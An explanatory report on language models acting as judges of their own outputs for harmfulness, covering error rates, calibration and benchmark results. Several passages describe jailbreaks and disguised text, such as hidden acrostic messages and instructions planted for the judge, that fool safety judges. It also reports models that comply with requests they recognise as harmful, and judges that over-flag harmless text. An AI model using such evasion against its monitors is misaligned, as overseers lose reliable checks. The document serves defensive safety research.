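# How an unreliable self-judge limits language models that align themselves by self-evaluation

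## What does it mean for a model to judge its own outputs?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text a fragment at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Some of what they write is harmful, such as threats, abuse, or instructions for making explosives. Alignment is the work of getting these models to behave as people intend, and the usual methods rely on human labellers to mark which of a model's answers are acceptable. In self-evaluation, the model does this job itself. It writes a draft, which the user does not yet see, and then receives another prompt to judge whether the draft is harmful. The surrounding software acts on the answer. A model used this way is called a self-judge, and the method's success depends on how often the self-judge misses harmful drafts and how often it flags harmless ones.

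In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) built one of the early methods for having a language model judge its own outputs. They took sentences written by GPT-2, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The probability of "Yes", divided by the sum of the two, served as a harm score between 0 and 1. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance, while the largest agreed with an automatic toxicity classifier 72.7% of the time, averaged over six kinds of offensive text, without being trained for the task.

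### Four uses of a verdict

Software can use the verdict to withhold a draft. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) had a fresh instance of the same model read each response and answer "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful", so that a filter could block the harmful ones. The model can also use the verdict to revise the draft. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) prompted a model to criticise its own answer and then rewrite it. A search can apply the verdict to unfinished text. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) scored partial drafts and steered the writing away from those that scored badly. Developers also train models on such verdicts, which changes the model itself. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions.

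A wrong verdict in a filter spoils one response, whereas a wrong verdict in training data pulls on everything the next model writes.

The word "self" applies somewhat loosely to these schemes. The judge in *LLM Self Defense* has the same weights as the writer but does not see the conversation. In the training stage of Constitutional AI, the judge is a separate model, usually one with only basic training. In both cases, no person checks the individual verdicts.

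### Why designers expected it to work

The main reason to have a model judge its own outputs is that judging often looks easier than producing. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". Spectators who could never play high-level chess can usually tell who is ahead. A machine-learning paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and a dozen to review, yet two reviewing committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. Leike also listed exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than checking it, and text written to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary text.

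Good recent evidence supports the general claim, though it concerns facts rather than harm. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained four families of open models on invented facts and tested them as they learned. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and recognition survived better than production when training moved on to unrelated material. One plausible explanation is that recognition requires only a choice between two answers, while production requires a sequence of correct choices. But when the researchers changed a fact, the models produced the new answer and still confirmed the old one as well, so a model can be good at accepting correct answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones.

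It is unclear how far this applies to harm. Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts from computational problems, where checking a solution can be provably easier than finding one, and from aesthetic judgement, which has no objective answer to check against. Harm fits none of these categories neatly, because some questions about it are factual, such as whether a recipe for a poison would work, while others are closer to taste, such as whether a joke is cruel.

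Another argument applies to harmful text and does not depend on judging being easier in general. A model may write something harmful because the prompt pushed it to, even though it could have given a better answer. Phute and colleagues note that a model that has begun a reply with "Absolutely!" tends to continue in the same way, because its training rewards probable continuations. Their judge reads only the finished response, not the prompt containing the attack.

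Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) found, on several tasks, that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at answering in the first place. On reasoning problems, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not comparably improve its ability to check them, although training it to check did improve its answers. However, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had subtler flaws.

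Self-evaluation is also attractive because it costs less. Training on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues replaced the harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on sixteen written principles, and Li and colleagues used self-evaluation without any further training.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 100 of them are harmful, so its harmless share, *h*, is 0.9. The judge's miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful drafts that it passes, and its false-alarm rate, *r*, is the share of harmless drafts that it flags. Let the miss rate be 20% and the false-alarm rate 10%.

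| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drafts | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Harmful drafts | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

If a filter withholds every draft that the judge flags, 830 drafts remain, and 20 of them are harmful. This reduces the harmful share from 10% to 2.4%, but the filter also withholds 90 harmless drafts, which are more than half of those flagged.

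The general formula for the harmful share after filtering is

*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *r*)*h*].

Filtering multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless drafts by *m*/(1 − *r*), which here is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This factor depends only on the judge's error rates, but the harmful share of the remaining drafts also depends on how often the model writes harmful text. If half of the 1,000 drafts had been harmful, the same judge would have let through 100 harmful drafts and 450 harmless ones, a harmful share of 18%. If a model writes only harmful text, discarding the flagged drafts cannot help, as Schick and colleagues had already pointed out.

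Filtering lowers the harmful share only if *m*/(1 − *r*) is below 1, that is, if the two error rates add up to less than 1. The Youden index, *J* = 1 − *m* − *r*, measures how far below 1 their sum is, and equals 0.7 in the example. A perfect judge has an index of 1, and a judge that guesses at random has an index of 0 because it flags harmful and harmless drafts equally often. A negative index means that the judge flags harmless drafts more often than harmful ones, so reversing its verdicts would do better.

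Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a judge. The judge in the example gets 890 of 1,000 drafts right, or 89%, while a program that always answers "harmless" gets 90% and catches no harmful drafts. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of the best constant answer, so a verifier facing 10% wrong candidates needs more than 90% accuracy to count as useful. By that standard the example judge is worse than useless, which seems too harsh for a judge that stops four in five harmful drafts. This happens because accuracy gives the same weight to blocking a harmless draft as to releasing a harmful one.

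In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges at Meta on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. One judge was 90% accurate but missed 36 of the violations, while the other was 85% accurate and missed only 20. They recommend the Youden index, *J*, or balanced accuracy, (1 + *J*)/2, which is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither changes with the proportion of harmful text in the test. The index gives equal weight to the rates of misses and false alarms. That suits their purpose of comparing how often different models break a rule, but the designer of a filter may care far more about misses and should look at both rates.

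### When "positive" means harmful, and when it means acceptable

Papers rarely use the terms "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate". They report a true positive rate (TPR, also called sensitivity) and a false positive rate (FPR, or one minus specificity). These rates need translating because papers disagree on what counts as positive. Phute and colleagues count a harmful response as positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which deals with checkers of computer code, counts a correct solution as positive, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) follows the same convention.

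| | "Positive" means harmful | "Positive" means acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, *m* | 1 − TPR | FPR |
| False-alarm rate, *r* | FPR | 1 − TPR |
| Youden index, *J* | TPR − FPR | TPR − FPR |

In *LLM Self Defense*, Llama 2 judged whether its own responses were harmful. When the prompt put the question before the response, the model missed 4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 42% of the benign ones, for a Youden index of 0.54. When the question came after the response, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 9%, for an index of 0.89. The test used only 50 harmful and 50 benign responses, and the researchers had picked explicitly harmful ones by hand, so the miss rates are probably lower than they would be for less obvious harm.

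Mixing up the conventions for "positive" can cause a large error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A harm judge with the same faults would have a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. After it filtered the 1,000 drafts, 3.6% of those left would be harmful. A reader who took "positive" to mean harmful would swap the two rates and expect 1.6%. The Youden index is 0.6 either way, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

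### Weak judges and miscalibrated judges

Many judges can give a score as well as a yes or no, such as the "Yes" share that Schick and colleagues computed. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Lowering the threshold makes the judge flag more outputs, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. The miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the Youden index therefore depend on the threshold, while two properties of the scores do not.

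Discrimination is how well a judge's scores rank harmful drafts above harmless ones, and a weak judge is one that discriminates poorly. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful draft gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration is how well the scores, read as probabilities, match how often drafts are actually harmful. For example, about 70% of the drafts that a calibrated judge gives a 70% chance of being harmful should be harmful. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

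A judge can have either fault without the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a judge that gives each of the 1,000 drafts a 10% chance of being harmful is right about the average but has an AUROC of 0.5. Because every draft gets the same score, no threshold can separate the harmful drafts from the harmless ones. A different judge might score each harmful draft 0.98 and each harmless draft 0.90. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its probabilities for the harmless drafts are far too high. With a threshold of 0.5 it would flag all 1,000 drafts, while a threshold of 0.94 would flag exactly the harmful ones.

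A single number that mixes the two properties can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so lower is better. The judge that scores everything alike gets 0.09, and the perfect ranker gets 0.73.

Real systems show the same separation between accuracy and calibration in milder forms. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are trained to detect harmful text in other models' conversations. On prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8%, which combines the share of harmful prompts it caught with the share of its flags that were right. Its expected calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%. Bai and colleagues similarly found that when the judge reasoned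 step by step, larger models judged better, but their probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and were no longer well calibrated.

The two faults, poor calibration and poor ranking, also respond to different treatment. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models for the probability that their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and coding questions were true. Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. In a separate test on models trained on human preferences, a single numerical adjustment to the probabilities corrected most of the miscalibration. This kind of adjustment stretches or shrinks the scores without reordering them, so it cannot help a judge that ranks harmful and harmless drafts in the wrong order. Choosing the right adjustment or threshold also usually requires some drafts with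 trustworthy labels, even though self-evaluation was meant to reduce the need for human labels.

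## How accurately do language models judge harmfulness?

Researchers need human-labelled text to measure a judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Published results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, and much of the difference comes from the choice of text.

The bleakest result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked four judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, some unchanged and others as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Labellers scored each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own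 classifier, all specialised models from 2024.

Developers usually use a fixed set of ordinary answers to validate language models as judges of harmfulness. An audit examined three ways that answers can differ from that set. Each model has its own writing style. Attacks can distort an answer, sometimes into very odd text. Some cases are also more ambiguous than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, is more ambiguous than explicit violence.

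For the main test, the researchers balanced the data so that half of the answers were harmful and guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On balanced data, these figures correspond to Youden indices of −0.10 and 0.16. A better threshold would not have made the judges reliable, since JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

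Asking several judges didn't help much either, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. The researchers collected 971 answers that at most one judge had judged correctly into a set called JudgeStressTest. To check that these answers were hard in general, they left out one judge at a time and looked at the answers that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the judges, with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of those answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would not have fallen. A second set, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge. Average accuracy on it is 70%, up from 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). This makes comparisons between attacks more trustworthy but leaves out the difficult cases.

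The test was unusually hard for a reason unrelated to the three shifts. To save labour, the researchers sent labellers only the answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The labellers found just 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. The data therefore excluded the answers that this judge had classed as safe, and every harmless answer that remained was one it had wrongly flagged. The results show how badly judges can do on text that a similar judge has flagged, but they don't estimate accuracy on everything a model writes.

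### Results on less selected text

The same HarmBench classifier did much better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), where it matched the human label on 88% of 400 answers to jailbreaks, a set that included refusals. Mu also compared five judging procedures that all ran on the same language model. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It matched the human label on 92% of the 400 answers and on 95% of a second set of 330, which contained no refusals.

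Accuracy makes the weaker procedures look better than they are on that second set, because only 73 of its answers were harmful and a program that labeled every answer "harmless" would score 78%. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, scored 85.5%, but Mu's other figures imply that it missed about 25% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. JADES missed about 8% and wrongly flagged 4%. Both used the same underlying model, so the gap comes from the procedure.

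Models also differ in which error they make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Most items are prompts or statements rather than model-written answers, so the error rates are only a rough guide to how these models would judge drafts.

| Judge | Miss rate, *m* | False-alarm rate, *r* | Youden index, *J* |
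|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 85% | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 27% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25% | 6% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19% | 10% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9% | 19% | 0.73 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have the same miss rate, but Llama reaches that rate by flagging nearly everything. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same index as Qwen 2.5 32B but lets through about twice as much harmful text.

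Larger recent models appear to do even better. To check the benchmark labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 of the items. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a balanced test, kappa equals the Youden index, so the two models matched the labels on about 94% of the items. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems, and the best detected 93–96% of harmful content. But the test deliberately excluded borderline requests, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, so this is close to a best case.

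Automated evaluators can also judge jailbreak attempts accurately. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 attempts, many of them against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a combination of three automated evaluators agreed with the human labels on 89% of them. Jailbreaking therefore does not inevitably reduce judges to near-chance accuracy, which seems to require weak judges, text that has already misled a judge, or both.

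### Violence and financial advice

Language models judge overt harm more consistently than bad advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose models judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. The requests included 300 for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The researchers had no human labels, so they measured whether the judges agreed with one another and whether each judge's verdict stayed the same when the answer was translated or reworded. Disagreement between judges means at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong verdict.

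In English, the judges' verdicts on safety matched 92% of the time for the violence group and 74% of the time for the advice group. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two judges that each call 95% of answers safe at random, for example, will agree on 90.5% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and handles any number of judges, was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice, so the judges agreed on advice about as often as chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while most of the other judges called nearly all of it safe. The judges disagreed about what "safe" means, so reading the answers more carefully wouldn't settle it.

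Even the violence result should be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4o mini refused most of the violent requests. The judges therefore mainly had to recognise refusals, which is easier than deciding whether a detailed answer is dangerous.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found it better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. GPT-4o mini sometimes stated a person's likely credit score without any warning about its reliability, and Gemini often failed to flag the omission even though its instructions included a question about warnings. This could partly explain the difference between the two groups, since financial advice, unlike violent text, is often harmful because of what it leaves out.

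A single average hides how much a judge's accuracy varies between types of harm. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violent drafts but only 40% of drafts that give harmful financial advice. On a test where 90% of the harmful drafts are violent and 10% give harmful financial advice, it catches 89.5% of them. In a banking application where those proportions are reversed, it catches 45.5%.

Measured accuracy varies widely between sets of responses and between categories of answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares the F1 scores of existing guard models on six sets of responses. Llama Guard 3 scores 89.8 on one set and 45.2 on another, though some of that gap may come from differing proportions of harmful text, which affect F1. In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians classified 1,200 answers to people who said they meant to treat themselves, and GPT-4o agreed with their final labels on 94%. Its F1 score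 was only 0.58 for the middle category, which held answers that were neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. This category had 48 answers, too few to lower the overall agreement much.

Within medicine, judges have erred in opposite directions, so a judge's leniency on one kind of medical question doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on another. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. On 50 items, GPT-5.5 approved 16 answers that the stricter of two clinicians rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician approved. Claude Opus, Gemini and Grok also leaned toward leniency. The main judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) was too strict. It called 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, when only 6.7% were unsafe by majority vote of the human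 raters. It caught every unsafe answer, but only 15% of its flags were right.

### Language, style and deliberate deception

Translating an answer can change a language model's verdict on it, although it should not change whether the answer is harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on the same advice in six languages. Claude Haiku's verdicts matched 80% of the time and Gemini's 87%. In one case, Gemini called an answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it lacked them too. For the violence group, agreement between judges fell from an alpha of 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu.

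Comparisons with native speakers are more encouraging, and suggest that a strong judge can work well outside English when given a clear yes-or-no question. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge's safe-or-unsafe verdicts agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. GPT-4o's average across the South Asian languages in *IndicSafe* (2026) was lower, at 0.63, but it had to choose among four labels, including "ambiguous", and many disagreements involved borderline answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.86 on a mixture of English, Chinese and mixed-language answers.

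Rewording a text within one language can also change a judge's verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote each piece of advice in ten ways, for example more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion at the end, while keeping the facts and the overall assessment. Gemini's safety verdicts then matched only 78% of the time. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tools for testing judges, also found that small changes in formatting or phrasing could alter verdicts, and that no judge it tested was robust throughout. Earlier work reviewed in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that starting an answer with an apology could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

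If harmless changes of style can change a judge's verdict, an attacker can search for changes that do so. The attacker can put instructions to the judge in the answer, or disguise harmful content so that the judge misses it but a person can recover it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on Chinese answers to 21 kinds of disguised request. All seven detected harmful answers less often when the answers hid a message in the first characters of successive lines. The reference labels came mostly from other language models, with experts checking a sample, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern. In the most extreme experiments that *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites, attacks tuned against a particular judge made it pass every harmful output. With a self-judge, the attacker controls only the user's prompt, so they must also get the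 model to write the deceptive text into its own draft. The disguised requests in the Chinese test achieved something very similar.

### What the judge is asked, and what it gets to read

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models as judges, using five prompts and 534 items from eight datasets. Six datasets covered unwanted content, such as encouragement of self-harm, illegal activity or malicious code, and the other two covered similarity and truthfulness. They dropped the models that couldn't produce a readable verdict, then the weaker models and prompts, which left 12 models and three prompts. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96.

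The two simplest prompts described the task and asked for a verdict with an explanation. Asking for the explanation first worked slightly better. A third prompt added detailed rules, and a fourth added worked examples to those rules. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best with the examples, while most smaller models did as well or better without them.

The fifth prompt, the most interesting one for self-evaluation, told the judge to write its own answer to the user's question before looking at the given one, compare the two, check its reasoning for mistakes and then decide. The results were worse and less consistent than with the same rules alone, and Biskupski and Kleber dropped this prompt after the first round. They did not isolate the cause. The comparison may have measured similarity rather than harmfulness, since a harmless answer may look nothing like the one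 the judge would have written.

Letting a model review and correct its first judgement lowered the score for nearly every combination of model and prompt, although GPT-4o's fell by only 0.01. When asked five times from scratch, with randomness set as low as possible, every remaining judge gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time. Repeating the question under these settings therefore mostly reproduces the original mistakes.

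These figures are favourable, but the test was fairly small. One person supplied all the labels, and only 34 items were jailbreaks. Accuracy scores can also hide refusals. Some models, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to judge harmful text, and content filters blocked so many requests to OpenAI's o-series models that the researchers had to exclude them. A designer has to decide whether to count a refusal as flagging the text as harmful.

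No prompt can make up for missing information. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into 416 records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks and asked six models to find them. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. They were considerably more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. *LLM Self Defense* also deprives the judge of context by hiding the user's prompt.

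### The limit set by human disagreement

All of these accuracies treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 1,050 answers and agreed on 92.6% of them. If both made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong about 3.9% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with either person's labels only about 96% of the time, and a judge could score higher only by sharing some of that person's mistakes.

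Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Mishra and colleagues used as their judge, agreed with the first annotator on 95.4% of the answers and with the second on 92.6%. That is already about the level at which the test stops being informative. The annotators also had different standards, as the first marked 161 answers as harmful and the second only 103. Based on the published counts, the same verdicts from the judge have a miss rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 3% if the first annotator is right, and 9% and 7% if the second is.

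When harmful text is rare, a few wrong labels distort the miss rate far more than the accuracy. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 drafts are harmful. If people mislabel 2% of the harmful drafts and 2% of the harmless ones, they label 116 drafts as harmful, 18 of which are harmless. A perfect judge would be 98% accurate by these labels but would appear to miss 18 of the 116, or 15.5%.

How much people disagree also depends on the kind of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harm to disabled people, annotators' agreement on whether a response was harmful averaged a kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and was 0.09 for pity. A low score on pitying language would therefore be weak evidence that a judge is poor. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled some of the prompts that a strong guard model had apparently misjudged, and gave 27.5%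 of them a different label. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were probably errors in the original labels.

Adding annotators can fix only part of the problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of annotator disagreement: mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear rules, and different values. A majority vote removes many of the mistakes, and better instructions can clarify the rules. But where people's values differ, as they do about some sexual content, a developer has to choose whose standard the judge should apply before its error rates can be meaningful.

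## Does a model that writes something harmful know that it is harmful?

A self-judge has a narrower job than the judges in most of these tests. It has to flag harmful drafts that the same model has just written, which are the cases where the model's safety training has already failed. However well the model judges other text, self-evaluation can help only if it sometimes writes harmful text that it can recognise as harmful. Recognition here means only that the model gives the right verdict when asked, which leaves open whether it understands harm as a person does.

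*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models often fail to resist requests they can recognise as harmful. The study used ReNeLLM, an automatic method for disguising harmful requests, to produce 500 jailbreak prompts. Seven models answered each prompt and, separately, judged whether it was harmful. Qwen 2.5 72B recognised all 500 as harmful but withstood only 21% of them when answering. Almost all the models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, recognised more of the prompts as harmful than they withstood.

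A model may or may not recognise a harmful request, and in either case may or may not respond harmfully, which gives four combinations. For two smaller models, Ding and colleagues also reported how often recognition and behaviour did not match under four kinds of jailbreak. The remaining figures come from subtraction.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the request, harmless response | 51% | 13% |
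| Recognised the request, harmful response | 21% | 62% |
| Did not recognise it, harmless response | 15% | 6% |
| Did not recognise it, harmful response | 13% | 19% |

Llama recognised 72% of the requests as harmful and responded harmlessly to 66%, so on average the gap is small. But the two groups only partly overlap, and a self-judge can help with the 21% of requests that Llama recognised as harmful and answered harmfully anyway. If software had blocked every response to a request that the model recognised as harmful, harmful responses would have fallen from 34% to 13% for Llama and from 81% to 19% for Qwen. Such a filter can't block the harmful responses in the last row of the table, because the model didn't recognise those requests as harmful. The third row is odder, since it implies that a model can respond safely without recognising the danger, though the model may have misunderstood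 some of those requests.

All the requests were harmful, so the test did not measure false alarms. A program that labeled everything harmful would have matched Qwen 2.5 72B's perfect score. In Hu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B flagged most harmless items and Qwen 2.5 32B flagged far fewer, so indiscriminate flagging could explain much of Llama's apparent recognition of harm but probably not Qwen 2.5 32B's.

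A model can also understand a request without recognising it as harmful. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) found that ten models failed to refuse 82% of the harmful requests whose meaning they could recover from an unfamiliar script, but a model's ability to say what a request means doesn't show that it judged the request harmful.

### Requests and responses

In their main test, Ding and his co-authors asked the model whether the request was harmful, whereas a self-judge usually judges the response. The two verdicts can differ. When a model refuses a harmful request, its response is harmless, but a filter that looked only at the request would block the refusal too. SDGO, the training method that the researchers built on the gap, therefore asks the model for both verdicts. The model can also judge a response before finishing it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) pauses the model partway through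 and asks whether the text so far is harmful.

A harmless-looking request can also produce a harmful response. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to perform everyday tasks, such as translating or summarising, on 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories that ranged from hate to graphic violence. Translation most often led to a harmful response, for an average of 51% of the texts across the models. Across all nine tasks, the rate was 39% for Gemini 3 Pro, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Llama 3 8B.

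To see whether the models could tell that the texts were harmful, Chu and colleagues repeated the translation task with 94 hateful texts and six older models. They gave the task once as before, once with an instruction to skip any safety check, and once with an instruction to do one first. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference, except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of harmful responses rose by 23 percentage points. Most of the other models probably weren't checking in the first place. Asking for a check cut the rate to below 5% for five of the six models. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 100% to 28%.

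Each model also acted consistently with its verdict in more than 93.5% of cases, refusing after it called a text harmful and going ahead after it called the text harmless. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish harmful from harmless text but do not always use that ability. This is encouraging for self-evaluation, because asking a model for a verdict is easy.

But the agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because a model that wrongly judges a text harmless and then translates it counts as consistent. The experiment also included no harmless texts, so it can't distinguish recognizing harm from a general wariness that the instruction may have prompted. And some people would not call these translations harmful, since a historian or a content moderator may need to read hateful material in another language.

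### Deleting the ability to write harmful text

These experiments compare what a model says with what it does. They don't show whether recognising harmful text and writing it depend on the same parts of the model. If the two abilities share the same parts, damaging one should damage the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by setting a small part of a model's parameters, or weights, to zero and checking which abilities remained. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and setting one to zero removes its contribution.

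The researchers began by jailbreaking each model and collecting its responses to harmful requests. For every weight *W* they then computed a score,

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*,

averaged over those responses. *L* is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful response, so a higher loss means a less likely response. Setting *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful response, and whose removal would make that response less likely.

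Many such weights also help with ordinary writing, so the researchers scored all the weights again on harmless instructions and responses, this time ignoring the sign, and exempted the most important ones. They set the remaining high-ranking harmful weights to zero. On separate data, they chose the two cut-offs that reduced harmful output most while preserving general ability. The zeroed weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

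The researchers then tried to make the pruned models comply. One method was prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. In one test with prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.04 after pruning, and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell from 0.17 to 0.00. General abilities such as factual recall declined only slightly, and instruction following declined the most.

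As a check, the researchers also deleted the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size. This had almost no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. When they selected weights using only one type of harm, such as malware, the pruned models also wrote less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. Different kinds of harmful writing therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights.

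To measure recognition, Orgad and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and harmless counterparts and asked whether each was harmful. In the table, any answer other than a clear "yes" counts as a failure to flag.

| Model | Miss rate, *m* | False-alarm rate, *r* | Youden index, *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 2% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | 0% | 32% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 1% | 0% | 0.99 |
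| Qwen 2.5 14B, pruned | 10% | 8% | 0.82 |

After pruning, both models could hardly write harmful responses, but they still flagged at least 90% of the harmful requests, so in that sense their recognition was largely intact. But the pruned Llama also flagged almost a third of the harmless requests, which would make it a much worse filter than the original. Pruning made the models more inclined to refuse in general. The pruned Qwen declined to answer the yes-or-no question 91% of the time, and the researchers got its verdicts only by supplying the opening words of a neutral answer.

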